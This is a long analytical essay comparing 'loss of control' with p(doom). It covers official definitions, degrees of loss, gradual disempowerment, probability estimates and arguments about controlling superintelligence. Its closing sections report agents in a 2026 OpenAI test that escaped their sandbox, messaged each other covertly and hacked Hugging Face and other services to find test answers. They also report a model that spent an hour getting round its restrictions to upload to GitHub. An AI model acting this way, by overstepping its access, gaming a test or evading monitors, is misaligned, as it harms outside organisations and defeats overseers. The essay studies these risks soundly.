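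Other readers found the question hard to interpret. It is unclear whose policy is meant, and a person might give different answers for the United Nations, American regulators and the heads of the leading laboratories. The question also seems to be about one decisive measure, when several modest ones might be enough together, although a set of measures could count as a single policy. The word "necessary" is another problem, because if either of two policies would work without the other, neither is necessary.

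A deeper objection is that no policy prevents extinction for certain. One reader asked whether Yudkowsky meant a policy that left a 50%, 10% or 1% risk. Another thought this pedantic, since someone who says a new hinge will fix a door doesn't need to add a probability. But the effects of a new hinge are better understood than those of an AI policy. A third imagined asking in 1920 for the minimum policy that would stop Germany from invading France in the next fifty years, and thought it would be better to ask which policies best support peace, and how.

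Yudkowsky's question also leaves out the downsides of a policy. A permanent halt might be enough to prevent extinction, but anyone who agrees with Bostrom about the risks worth running for a cure would think it gives up too much. To compare a halt with a milder policy, they would need to estimate the risk under each, as one critic in the discussion already preferred to do.

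## What loss of control means

Replacing p(doom) with "loss of control" makes a discussion clearer only if the new term is less ambiguous, and definitions of loss of control vary considerably. Other industries offer little guidance on how to define it. Stix and colleagues found that in aviation the term can mean that an aircraft leaves its intended flight path, and in nuclear regulation it can mean either a runaway chain reaction or a missing radioactive source.

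### Six definitions

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control as one or more general-purpose AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes advanced AI systems operating outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control". The 2025 edition of the International Report used the same phrase. Stix and colleagues pointed out that the phrase left open whether loss of control included cases where recovery was possible but very difficult and expensive, which the report's 2026 definition does include.

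The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI (GPAI), sets a lower threshold for loss of control. It refers to risks from people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". As Stix and colleagues read this, failing to direct the model reliably could count as loss of control, even if people can still switch it off. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) define loss of control as the failure of human oversight to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences.

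The broadest official definition is in the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in the US Senate that September. A scenario qualifies if an AI system does any one of seven things:

- It behaves contrary to its instructions or programming.
- It deviates from rules that its designers or operators set.
- It changes its operating rules or safety constraints without authorisation.
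- It operates beyond its intended scope.
- It pursues goals that its designers or operators did not intend.
- It subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms.
- It otherwise behaves unpredictably in a way that harms humanity.

Only the last of these mentions harm. *California SB 53* (2025) lists loss of control among the possible catastrophic risks of advanced AI, alongside AI-enabled hacking and biological attacks. According to a bill analysis from the California State Assembly, losing control of a frontier model, meaning one of the most advanced, is a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury.

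| Source | AI it applies to | Control or oversight | Can people regain control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | general-purpose AI | control | only at extreme cost, or never |
| *Singapore Consensus* | advanced AI | control | no clear path |
| EU *Code of Practice* | general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk | control | not specified |
| Somani and colleagues (RAND) | autonomous, general-purpose AI | oversight | not specified |
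| Senate bill | any AI system | both | not specified |
| California SB 53 | frontier models | control | not specified; the test is death or injury |

The definitions contain little about how capable the AI must be. The International Report adds that a system would need to evade oversight, carry out long-term plans and stop people from taking countermeasures. Stix and colleagues found that some other writers reserve the term for AI more intelligent than people, or for superintelligence. The Senate bill's definition would cover even a simple system, such as a spam filter, that broke one of its operator's rules.

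An operator can also have oversight of a system without control over it, if they can see it misbehaving but can't stop it. An operator who has a working off switch but no way of noticing misbehaviour has control without oversight, and won't know when to use the switch.

Obedience isn't the same as control either. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) explains that developers can let a system interpret requests for itself, so that it rejects harmful ones and follows harmless ones correctly, but this gives it more autonomy. Under the Senate bill, a system that refused its operator's order to help build a weapon would be acting contrary to its instructions, even if its developers had trained it to refuse. The paper's own definition has a different problem. It treats control as lost when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer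 a system. If unpredictability alone is enough, people have never fully controlled large language models, because developers can't always predict how a newly trained one will behave.

People disagree about whether losing control is bad in itself. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) describes a view that it is a psychological harm whatever happens next. The more common view is that it is a hazard, like driving with failed brakes, which may or may not end in an injury.

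### Deviation, bounded and strict

Stix and colleagues responded to this disagreement by dividing loss of control into degrees. They place each event on two axes. Severity is how many people the event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, both by stopping the AI system and by stopping whatever process it has started. They compare this to stopping a row of dominoes in mid-fall, which doesn't include standing the fallen ones up again. The axes give three degrees:

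- **Deviation:** an AI system causes some harm or inconvenience, but people can contain it fairly easily.
- **Bounded loss of control:** the damage is great, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- **Strict loss of control:** the harm is as severe as possible and permanent, as in human extinction.

In one bounded scenario, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, and hospitals and ports can operate only very slowly. People eventually take the systems offline, but the AI resists removal and recovery is slow.

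To find the boundaries, Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four official definitions. Only 12 were detailed enough to estimate their economic cost, which ranged from $30 billion to $550 trillion. Of those 12, four ended in extinction and eight were bounded. The line between deviation and bounded loss of control is $1.4 billion, the inflation-adjusted value of the $1 billion threshold that the US government used in a 2011 assessment to classify a cyberattack on data as a national-level event.

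None of the 12 scenarios fell below that line, so Stix and colleagues concluded that "loss of control" doesn't cover minor events like those that happen today. This is weak evidence about what the term means, because most of the works they reviewed didn't use it, and they had chosen works about the implications of future AI progress, which are unlikely to spend much time on small accidents. Their legal argument is better. The EU code treats loss of control as a systemic risk, which must have a significant impact on the EU market, and one company's lost data would not.

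The two axes also turn out to be one. Stix and colleagues had no separate measure of persistence, so they used the same cost estimate for both:

Severity = persistence = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) / log₁₀(550 trillion)

An event that costs $1.4 billion therefore scores 62 on each axis (100 × 9.15 / 14.74). Every scenario lies on the diagonal, so the graph can't show harm that is mild but permanent, or severe but brief.

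This matters most for futures in which people never regain control but live comfortably. Their economic cost might be zero, which would make them deviations, although many people would consider them among the most important losses of control. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* avoids the problem by classifying cases by how hard it is to regain control instead of by damage. It uses the International Report's definition and separates cases where regaining control is extremely costly from cases where it is impossible. Governments can plan how to contain the first kind but can only try to prevent the second. The impossible cases need not end in extinction, and could range from a dystopia to the complete marginalisation of humanity.

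### Control as getting what one wants

The definitions so far concern whether people can control AI. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) object that discussions of the subject rarely explain what control is. They also think people mostly care about other things, such as a reliable supply of food, and that controlling AI is at best a means to these. They give the example of a farmer who can't cook and so goes hungry despite a great harvest.

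They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. The goals can't be a foregone conclusion, so nobody controls the sunrise by wanting it to happen. Luck isn't enough either, so winning the lottery doesn't show that the winner was in control. A person, company or country needs four things to be in control:

- **Goal setting:** it can choose goals and change them later.
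- **A control loop:** it can sense what is happening, decide what to do and act, over and over.
- **Requisite variety:** it has enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way. The term comes from cybernetics, the study of control and communication.
- **Goal alignment:** the people and machines doing parts of the work aren't pursuing conflicting goals.

For example, suppose a manager wants to keep an office building between 18°C and 22°C. The manager must be free to choose that range, and needs a thermostat that measures the temperature and turns on the heating. The heating has to be powerful enough for the coldest day of the year. Even then, the manager may fail if the tenants on one floor prefer 15°C and run the air conditioning all winter.

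AI can interfere with any of the four without being superintelligent. Recommendation algorithms can draw people away from goals that were good for them. People who rely on AI for decisions may lose the skill to make their own. A customer-service chatbot can offer discounts that its company's policy forbids. Fake evidence made with AI can overwhelm a court that has only enough staff to examine a little of it, even though nobody has lost control of an AI system and no AI system has gained control of anything. Chin and colleagues conclude that people can already lose control as the paper defines it, and could long before AI existed.

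Control in this sense also depends on who holds it and at what level. A company might lose control of its chatbot but still control its finances. Similarly, people might keep control of what they care about without directly controlling every AI system.

This account is useful for finding out what has gone wrong, because it gives an investigator four things to check. It is less useful for identifying a particular danger, since it also covers a flood that overwhelms a town's defences. Chin and colleagues let the meaning of "plausible" and "reliable" depend on the context and on whoever sets the goals. People whom AI had gradually taught to want very little might therefore achieve all their goals and seem to be in control. Requiring that people can change their goals helps with this problem, but someone would have to judge whether they still had that ability.

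Some writers reject the whole discussion because they think humanity never had control and so can't lose it. Chin and colleagues reply that imperfect control can still be meaningful. Someone who can usually steer events towards what they want is in a different position from someone who can't steer them at all.

### When no system rebels

The definition in terms of goals covers a danger that some official definitions miss. In 2025 Kulveit and colleagues described gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence little by little without any AI system turning against them. As Chin and colleagues summarise the argument, incentives could separately pull the economy, culture and governments away from what people want. Eventually people would be "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes".

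Suppose a company lets AI make its investment decisions because AI makes them faster and better. Its competitors have to do the same or lose business. Regulators then need AI to keep up with the companies, and after some years nobody understands the decisions well enough to overrule them. Every step is voluntary, and every system does what its owner asks. An off switch would help little, because anyone who used it would be ruined.

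The International Report calls this kind of development passive loss of control. In active loss of control, AI systems themselves undermine human control. The report's section on loss of control is about the active kind, and its section on human autonomy discusses some similar passive scenarios. The Singapore Consensus includes both kinds in its definition and mentions gradual disempowerment by name. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* classes gradual disempowerment as accidental loss of control, together with AI systems that interact too fast for people to intervene. Stix and colleagues leave gradual disempowerment out because it is too uncertain for their method. Two assessments of the risk of loss of control may therefore differ only because one of them excludes the passive kind.

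### Four test cases

Applying the definitions to the same events shows how much they differ. Consider four cases:

- **Deleted database:** a company tells an AI agent to change nothing, and the agent deletes its database, as has happened in reality. The company stops the agent and restores a backup.
- **Escape:** an agent leaves its test environment for other computers. Engineers find it and shut it down three weeks later, at modest cost and with nobody hurt.
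- **Obedient economy:** AI systems run the economy and each obeys its owner, but no person, company or government can change the overall direction.
- **Pandemic:** a person asks an AI system to help design a pathogen, the system does so, and the person releases it.

The entries below are the most natural readings, since the definitions' authors did not have these cases in mind.

| Definition | Deleted database | Escape | Obedient economy | Pandemic |
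|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Report | no | no | only as passive loss | no |
| Singapore Consensus | no | perhaps, until the shutdown | yes | no |
| EU code | if read literally | if read literally | no | no |
| Somani and colleagues | no | perhaps | unclear | no |
| Senate bill | yes | yes | no | if the system broke its rules |
| California SB 53 | no | no | probably not | no |
| Stix and colleagues | deviation | deviation | outside their scope | no |
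| Chin and colleagues | yes, for the company | yes, for the developer | yes, for humanity | yes, for the victims |

Whether deleting the database counts as loss of control depends on the word "reliably" in the EU code. An agent that ignores one instruction in ten is clearly unreliable. If it ignores one in a million, most people would say they can direct it reliably, even if it deleted a database that one time. The code doesn't set a threshold between these rates.

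Whether the escaped agent counts as a loss of control can depend on when someone judges it. During the three weeks, the engineers may have had no clear path to regaining control, so the event would have met the Singapore definition. Afterwards they know that a path existed and that it cost little. The International Report's definition depends on the actual cost of recovery, so by that definition the agent was never out of control, although nobody could have known this at the time. A government deciding whether to declare an emergency needs a definition it can apply before the outcome is known.

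In the obedient economy, each owner could switch off their own system, so nobody has lost the ability that the EU code describes. But if switching the systems off would stop food deliveries, the owners have that ability only in a technical sense. The International Report's phrase "outside of anyone's control" is just as hard to apply, because each system is under its owner's control but the systems as a whole might not be under anyone's.

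The definitions come closest to agreeing on the pandemic. The AI system did what its user wanted, and the EU code and SB 53 both list biological attacks separately from loss of control. The Senate bill also lists weaponisation separately, but it would count the same event as a loss-of-control scenario too if the user had tricked the system into breaking its developer's rules. For Chin and colleagues, the victims lost control because they could not protect their health, while the person who released the pathogen set a goal and achieved it. The size of the disaster doesn't determine whether it counts as loss of control. Two of the 12 scenarios that Stix and colleagues plotted were engineered pandemics, so an equally deadly outbreak could be a bounded loss of control if an AI system had caused it against human wishes.

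### Whether the term is clearer than p(doom)

"Loss of control" covers a wider range of events than "doom". Doom might mean extinction or disempowerment, while loss of control can also include something as minor as a deleted database. If someone asks how likely loss of control is by 2040, a person who uses the Senate bill's definition should answer 100%, because it has already happened. The same person might answer 1% for strict loss of control. These answers differ by a factor of 100, whereas in the earlier example of one person with six possible values of p(doom), the largest was only about six times the smallest.

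Two people who both call loss of control a serious risk may want quite different safeguards, as may two people who both put the probability of doom at 40%. A legislator who has read about disobedient software might want companies to keep better backups, while a researcher who expects extinction might want an international treaty. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) warns that treating all degrees of loss of control as the same could lead governments to overreact to minor failures and underprepare for serious crises.

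Unlike p(doom), the term "loss of control" doesn't come with a percentage that makes it look precise. But it can make control sound like something people either have or don't. An AI policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) called loss of control "poorly defined to date" and said it covers a "very wide spectrum". The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, tries to reflect this spectrum with warning levels from 0 to 5. In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, it defines loss of control itself by whether an operator can still prevent, constrain or reverse unwanted outcomes.

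As with doom, speakers can remove most of the ambiguity by saying who has lost control of which systems, for how long, and what it would take to get it back. Small losses of control are easier to define than doom, because engineers can test whether they can shut down a particular agent within a minute. Large losses raise the same problem as disempowerment, since failed attempts to regain control don't prove that the loss is permanent. Stix and colleagues point out that if people lose control gradually, they may be unable to say when they lost it.

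The main advantage of "loss of control" is that several official bodies have defined it in writing. Their definitions conflict, but critics can compare them and ask for changes. The International Report, for example, improved its definition between editions with new wording on how hard it is to regain control. No institution defines "doom", so each speaker has to define it again.

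## Whether loss of control is more certain than doom

People who would rather discuss loss of control than p(doom) often regard loss of control as more certain than doom. AI systems can take power and kill everyone only if people first lose control of them, so loss of control is at least as likely as extinction through an AI takeover. Barrett and colleagues accordingly describe loss of control as a pathway to existential catastrophe.

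The case for loss of control also needs fewer assumptions than the case for doom. Sienicki and Sienicki divide a typical route from dangerous AI to extinction into seven stages and ask for a separate argument at each transition. The harm has to spread, people have to fail to stop it, it has to become a civilisation-scale disaster, and attempts to survive or recover have to fail. Someone who argues only for loss of control can stop where people fail to intervene, without explaining what the AI does next. But if they mean a permanent loss, they still have to explain why every later attempt to regain control would fail.

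In 1951, Turing thought that machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should at some stage expect them "to take control". The passage, which Russell quotes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* (2022), contains no prediction of extinction.

A few people explicitly contrast loss of control with p(doom). One LessWrong user is unsure about doom but strongly expects superhuman AI to have the final say in everything, and suggests also talking about "p(takeover)". A commenter on *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* also asks for separate probabilities of takeover and extinction.

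### Which event is more likely

Suppose there is a 20% chance that people lose control of AI, and a 30% chance of an existential catastrophe if they do. Suppose also that there is a 6% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI that people still control, for example because terrorists use it to design a pathogen. Then:

P(doom) = 0.20 × 0.30 + 0.06 = 0.12

Loss of control is more likely than doom, at 20% compared with 12%. But it accounts for only half of the risk of doom, so even a perfect method of keeping control would leave a 6% chance of doom.

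The argument from logic shows only that loss of control is at least as likely as the doom that results from it (6% in the example). It doesn't cover the other 6%, which is the chance of doom without loss of control. For loss of control to be more likely than doom overall, loss of control without doom (14%) must be more likely than doom without loss of control.

An entry in Open Philanthropy's 2023 AI Worldview Contest reached almost the same total in the opposite order. It estimated the risks if people develop AGI by 2070. It began with Metaculus forecasts of a 38% chance that the world's population would fall by at least a tenth over some five-year period before 2100, and a 46% chance that AI would be the cause if a global catastrophe occurred. Multiplying these gives 17%, and dividing by a 65% chance of AGI by 2070 gives 26%. The entry then judged that people would have lost control of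 AI in 35% of these catastrophes, and that 63% of the catastrophes with loss of control would be unrecoverable, compared with 35% of the others.

| | Illustration | Contest entry |
|---|---|---|
| Control lost, existential catastrophe | 6% | 5.7% |
| Control lost, no existential catastrophe | 14% | 3.3% |
| Control kept, existential catastrophe | 6% | 6.0% |
| **All loss of control** | **20%** | **9.1%** |
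| **All existential catastrophe** | **12%** | **11.7%** |

The contest entry's figures are rounded, and its 9.1% is too low as an estimate of all loss of control. It counts only cases that kill at least a tenth of humanity, so it leaves out a takeover that kills no one and an escaped system that people recapture. The starting figure of 26% is also weak. The entry acknowledges that nobody knows how the Metaculus forecasters reached their answers, and the division by 65% assumes that AI causes no such catastrophe unless AGI arrives by 2070. The example still shows that someone can, without contradiction, think doom is more likely than a disastrous loss of control.

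People sometimes treat doom and loss of control as the same event. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) introduces a list of p(doom) figures as estimates of extinction from losing control of superintelligence. The list includes Amodei's 10% to 25%, but in the interview the paper quotes, his figure covered both the risk of something going wrong with the model and the risk of something going wrong with "people, organizations, nation states". It therefore doesn't show how likely he thinks loss of control is.

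Which of the two is more likely also depends on how they are defined. If doom includes permanent disempowerment, and "loss of control" means that humanity permanently loses power over the future, then every loss of control is doom. In the illustration, p(doom) would rise to 20% + 6%, or 26%, and loss of control would be the less likely event. Strict loss of control, which Stix and colleagues define as extinction, is also always doom. Loss of control can be more likely than doom only if it includes cases too mild or temporary to count as doom.

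### Aguirre's case that nobody could control superintelligence

Aguirre (2025), in *Control Inversion*, makes a much stronger claim. Anthony Aguirre, of the Future of Life Institute, argues that people would almost inevitably lose control of superintelligence if they built it on the current path. By meaningful control he means that people can understand the system, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. He gives three reasons why they couldn't do all this:

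- Control is adversarial. It pits people against something faster and better at strategy than they are, so they would eventually lose whatever restrictions they began with.
- Even a perfectly aligned superintelligence would think too fast and too deeply for people to direct it in any meaningful way.
- Companies and countries are racing one another and gain by delegating more to AI, so they won't put strong controls in place.

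Aguirre illustrates the second reason with a chief executive who experiences time at one-fiftieth the company's speed. For every week the executive experiences, the company goes through almost a year. By the time the executive reads and answers a report, the staff have long since had to decide without an answer. Even if the staff are entirely loyal, the executive is no longer running the company.

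Aguirre's argument doesn't depend on AI killing anyone. Import AI, a newsletter about AI research, summarises it as a warning that even if people survive, they will have unintentionally disempowered themselves. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) is even less specific about what would happen. It argues that misaligned AGIs would have a reason to disempower people, who might otherwise disable or correct them, and that deploying power-seeking AGIs is an unacceptable risk even if nobody can identify how they would gain power. Similarly, a chess novice can expect to lose to a grandmaster without knowing which moves will beat them.

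This argument makes loss of control likely only if people build superintelligence. Someone who accepted the whole argument but gave superintelligence a 50% chance should put loss of control at about 50%. Aguirre also allows that people might control a superintelligence built very carefully from formally verified parts (software with mathematically proven properties), though he thinks developers would have to reverse almost all their current priorities to build one that way.

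His definition also makes control easy to lose, because it requires people to understand the system. According to *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026), researchers can pick out individual features inside large models but can't yet explain the models' decisions. By this standard, people already lack something that meaningful control requires, yet they haven't suffered a disaster. But people control many things they don't understand. Patients, for example, can refuse an operation even if they can't follow everything the surgeon does.

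Aguirre's best answer is that patients can ask another surgeon. The same paper describes the political philosopher Philip Pettit's view that people can contest how someone uses power over them only if they can tell when that use is arbitrary, which takes a similar level of understanding. Nobody would understand a superintelligence that well unless they relied on other AI systems to judge it, and then they would need a way to check those systems.

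In an earlier essay, *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre wanted any guarantee that people can control an AI system to include a probability of failure and a justification for it, as engineers do for other dangerous machines. The same standard should apply to the claim that control will fail. Tegmark calls the probability of losing control the "Compton constant", and estimating it raises the same difficulties as estimating p(doom).

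### Living in a state of vulnerability

Stix and colleagues don't give a probability, but they think it highly unlikely that society can avoid a loss-of-control threat forever. They expect AI systems to become more capable, and companies and governments to gain more from using them for important work with fewer restrictions. Eventually, they expect, some system will have enough ability and access to cause a loss of control as soon as something goes wrong. They call this a "state of vulnerability" and compare it to a bomb that needs only a spark. People might grant the system this access, or it might gain it by evading its limits.

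A malfunction would trigger the loss of control. It could be misalignment or a "pure malfunction", an error in a system whose goals are fine. For example, when users asked the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3 about a rare string of letters, the models explained the word "distribute" instead. Even if researchers solved misalignment, they would also have to guarantee that no pure malfunction ever triggered a loss of control. Stix and colleagues write that "every deployment is a roll of the dice" without that guarantee.

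An unlikely event can become almost certain if the risk recurs often enough. If a vulnerable society had a 1% chance of losing control each year, and the years were independent, the chance over a century would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. Over five centuries it would exceed 99%. But if better safeguards cut the yearly chance by a tenth every year, the chance of ever losing control would be slightly under 10%. So a risk that never reaches zero doesn't have to end in disaster if it falls fast enough.

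The argument also leaves out steps between malfunction and loss of control. Every complex system malfunctions sometimes, but explaining the wrong word endangered nobody. A malfunction can cause loss of control only if it is serious, affects a system with enough power and gets past the safeguards in place. Stix and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle, saying that because nobody could prove such a world safe, people should assume it is unsafe. This is a good reason to prepare, but it isn't evidence that loss of control is likely. They themselves advise keeping the danger suspended indefinitely through testing, monitoring and emergency plans, which would be hopeless if loss of control were certain.

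### Certain in one sense, alarming in another

Critics can object that "loss of control" changes meaning partway through the argument. The Senate bill's definition covers any AI system that breaks its instructions, and loss of control in that sense is certain. The phrase can also mean that humanity can never again direct its own future, which is alarming but far from certain. Someone who uses the same phrase for both may treat the second as certain because the first is.

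Stix and colleagues' conclusion covers a wide range of outcomes, including bounded loss of control, which people can contain and whose damage starts at $1.4 billion. A reader could accept that an AI accident on that scale is nearly inevitable and still think permanent loss of control is very unlikely.

People can similarly confuse what could happen with what will happen. Franzen (2026) reports in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* that Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI could take over the entire internet in 6 to 12 months. People can agree that this is possible but disagree completely about how likely it is.

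Defenders can reply that small and large failures may have the same causes. An agent that ignores an instruction and deletes a database does little lasting harm, partly because its owner has a backup and can switch it off. A more capable agent with the same fault might do much more. Minor failures are therefore evidence about major ones, but they can't show that a major failure is certain, because people learn from them and correct the fault.

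A more careful version of the claim is that permanent loss of control is more likely than extinction through AI takeover. This is true as long as AI systems might take over and let people live. The claim compares two uncertain events, so someone who puts the probability of such extinction at 0.1% and of permanent loss of control at 0.2% can accept it.

### Whether losing control would do harm

Losing control might also be harmless. *What would power-seeking misaligned AGI actually do*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues from evolutionary biology and game theory that powerful agents often settle into arrangements other than conquest. It concludes that misaligned AGI would be quite unlikely to subjugate or wipe out humanity and might well cooperate with people. Cooperation is most plausible while each side can still hurt the other. If superintelligence became so strong that people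 could neither threaten it nor offer it anything, it would have much less reason to cooperate.

A separate question is whether AI systems could gain power without people losing it. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, mostly assumes that AI systems will gain substantial power and asks whether human disempowerment would follow. He counts money as a form of power because it helps with many goals, and an AI system could earn money by making everyone richer. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* points out that many other kinds of power, such as military power, are zero-sum, so one side's gain is the other's loss.

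According to Chin and colleagues, Nyholm has argued that self-control is usually good while control over others, as in slavery, is not, so some forms of control over AI might be wrong. By contrast, *Against Agents as an Approach to Aligned Transformative AI* places such a high value on human autonomy that it concludes even aligned superintelligent agents would probably bring about a kind of existential catastrophe.

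In the illustration, this dispute is about the 30%. If the chance of an existential catastrophe after loss of control were 3%, the 20% chance of losing control would add only 0.6 percentage points to p(doom) instead of 6. Loss of control would still be more likely than doom, but there would be much less reason to worry about it. Anyone who wants people to act on the 20% therefore has to explain what they expect to happen after control is lost, unless they think losing control is bad enough in itself. Leaving out that step is what made the argument more certain.

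### Danger from AI that people control

In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) thinks the argument starts in the wrong place, because the main danger of superintelligence is the power it would give to whoever uses it, whether or not anyone loses control of it. He imagines a member of a doomsday cult asking a superintelligence for help in making and releasing a deadly virus. In the 1990s a real doomsday cult, Aum Shinrikyo in Japan, tried to bring about an apocalypse, and police found that it had enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill over four million people.

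Developers can train AI systems to refuse such requests, but Nielsen doubts this will last. The biologist Kevin Esvelt found that retraining an openly available model to give far more help with pandemic agents cost only a few hundred dollars. Armies and people who want AI without restrictions will also build their own systems. Nielsen's main concern is whether there are "recipes for ruin", cheap and easy technologies that could kill most of humanity. If they exist, superintelligence might find them quickly, even if it did exactly what its users wanted.

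Nielsen thinks the focus on rogue AI has led people into two mistakes. Some find it implausible that machines will escape control and therefore dismiss the whole risk. Others accept the risk and work on alignment, which makes AI more attractive to customers and so speeds up its development. For example, developers made ChatGPT more polite by training it on human ratings, and its success helped set off the current AI race.

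In the illustration, the danger Nielsen describes falls within the 6% chance of doom from AI that people still control. If someone who agreed with him raised that 6% to 24%, P(doom) would be 30%, higher than the 20% chance of losing control, and only a fifth of that 30% would come from loss of control. A government that planned only for loss of control would then miss most of the danger.

Nielsen accepts that AI could go rogue and that keeping control may be "helpful and desirable". A defender of the loss-of-control framing can argue that control is also necessary, because a government can't enforce rules about how people use an AI system if nobody can make the system follow rules. This answers the objection that control is irrelevant, but it doesn't show that control is enough. The broad definition that Chin and colleagues use covers Nielsen's danger, but only because it doesn't require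 the AI to have escaped anyone's control.

### Whether people will keep control

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to remain in control even of very advanced AI. The fear, as they describe it, is that greater capabilities will give AI systems more power, and that more power will lead to loss of control. People who worry about superintelligence usually assume that nobody can prevent the first of these, so they try to give powerful systems the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities are likely to keep increasing indefinitely, but think people can stop capable systems from gaining dangerous power.

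Narayanan and Kapoor don't think a person has to approve every decision, since the approver would either slow the system down too much or approve decisions without really checking them. An operator can instead monitor the system and step in when it behaves oddly, give it only the access it needs, and build in circuit breakers that halt it automatically. They expect more and more human jobs to consist of this kind of work. They also think companies will want such control, because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be profitable. They give the example of Cruise, a self-driving car company that took more risks than its competitor Waymo, lost its licence and fell behind.

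Stix and colleagues expect the opposite, that economic pressure will push companies to remove restrictions. The 2010 Flash Crash supports both sides. Trading algorithms helped cause it, and markets lost more than a trillion dollars in 36 minutes. Nielsen cites it as evidence that people hand important decisions to machines, while Narayanan and Kapoor cite it because regulators responded with new curbs on trading. People did delegate too much, but they were able to correct the mistake because the damage was recoverable.

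Narayanan and Kapoor also discuss a less successful case, social media, where they think companies have arguably neglected safety and regulators have been slow to act, partly because it is hard to prove that a recommendation algorithm caused a particular harm. A car crash is much easier to attribute. Their examples suggest that people keep control where failures are quick and visible, so they are less reassuring about a gradual loss of control. The essay also leaves out military AI, where competition may be strongest. Nielsen's most worrying example of delegation is the Soviet Union's Dead Hand, a system designed to launch nuclear weapons automatically if the country's leaders were killed.

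Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the probability of losing control might not be low. They describe what they consider the median outcome and say that they haven't tried to quantify probabilities. A person could agree that people will most likely keep control and still put the chance of losing it at 20%.

### Whether humanity had control to lose

Lee (2021) answers the title question of *Are We Losing Control?* with "no", because "we can't lose what we don't have". Lee, an engineer, spent most of a 40-year career believing he had designed his software himself. He now thinks programming languages, existing code and users shaped it more than his own decisions did. He compares software to fishing boats in Brittany, where bad boats sank and builders copied the ones that came back. In the same way, technologies spread if people adopt them, and they change those people in the process. Lee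 also finds it absurd to imagine 7.8 billion people collectively controlling anything.

If Lee is right, "humanity loses control" can't describe a single moment when someone hands control over. He still thinks people can use laws and education to nudge technology in a better direction. They could lose that influence too if AI systems came to write the laws and do the educating. Lee concedes in Rorotoko's *The Coevolution* (2020) that people who fear losing control of AI won't be reassured to hear that they never really had it.

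## Whether loss of control is easier to observe and reduce

Someone may prefer to talk about loss of control because it seems easier to work on, even if they doubt that it is more certain than doom. AI systems have already escaped people's control in minor ways, and engineers can study these cases and test remedies, whereas nobody can study small extinctions to learn how to prevent a complete one. The argument is also that known measures reduce these minor losses of control. This helps with catastrophic risk only if people can learn about the worst cases from the minor ones.

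### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software weaknesses. The models ran as agents, which carry out long series of actions on their own. OpenAI had relaxed some of their safeguards for the test but meant to keep the models off the internet. They got online anyway, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They exchanged unauthorised messages and broke into OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They also entered four other services, which Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) does not name.

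The agents targeted Hugging Face without being told to, because they were looking for answers to the test. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the incident. One agent wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized", but the attack went ahead. Most of the agents already had the right answers by then, so the break-in did not improve their scores. They had wrongly concluded that the test would also check how they had found the answers.

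OpenAI took a long time to notice. An agent left the first unauthorised message on 12 May, and an internal team saw some of the messages and the forbidden internet access later that month. When the agents' activity caused an outage in early July, the managers who handled it didn't know what the messages meant, and they repaired the system and let testing resume. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, three days before an OpenAI security alert led to an investigation. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out that OpenAI was not aware of the attack while it was happening. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison adds that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked for the credentials to be cancelled and found that they already had been.

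OpenAI could still stop what was happening once it understood it. It began shutting down the test runs on 19 July, isolated the model mainly responsible and delayed its largest training runs. Chin and colleagues distinguish between levels of control. By their distinction, OpenAI lost control of what its agents did but could still decide whether they ran at all.

Most of this account comes from OpenAI. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research published their own 91-page analysis, but OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, so the analysis does not cover the signs missed in May or the discovery on 19 July.

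### Other incidents, and how to classify them

The breach was one of several. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* reports at least three escapes from OpenAI's test environments in three weeks. Meta disclosed that a model it was developing had hacked another organisation's system after an outside testing company set up the test wrongly, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a news story that Representative Ted Lieu's office reposted. Anthropic also disclosed security incidents.

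In another case, an OpenAI model spent an hour finding a way round its restrictions to upload its work to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Earlier models had given up when blocked. OpenAI concluded that checking an agent's actions one at a time is no longer enough, because a monitor has to work out what the whole sequence of actions would lead to.

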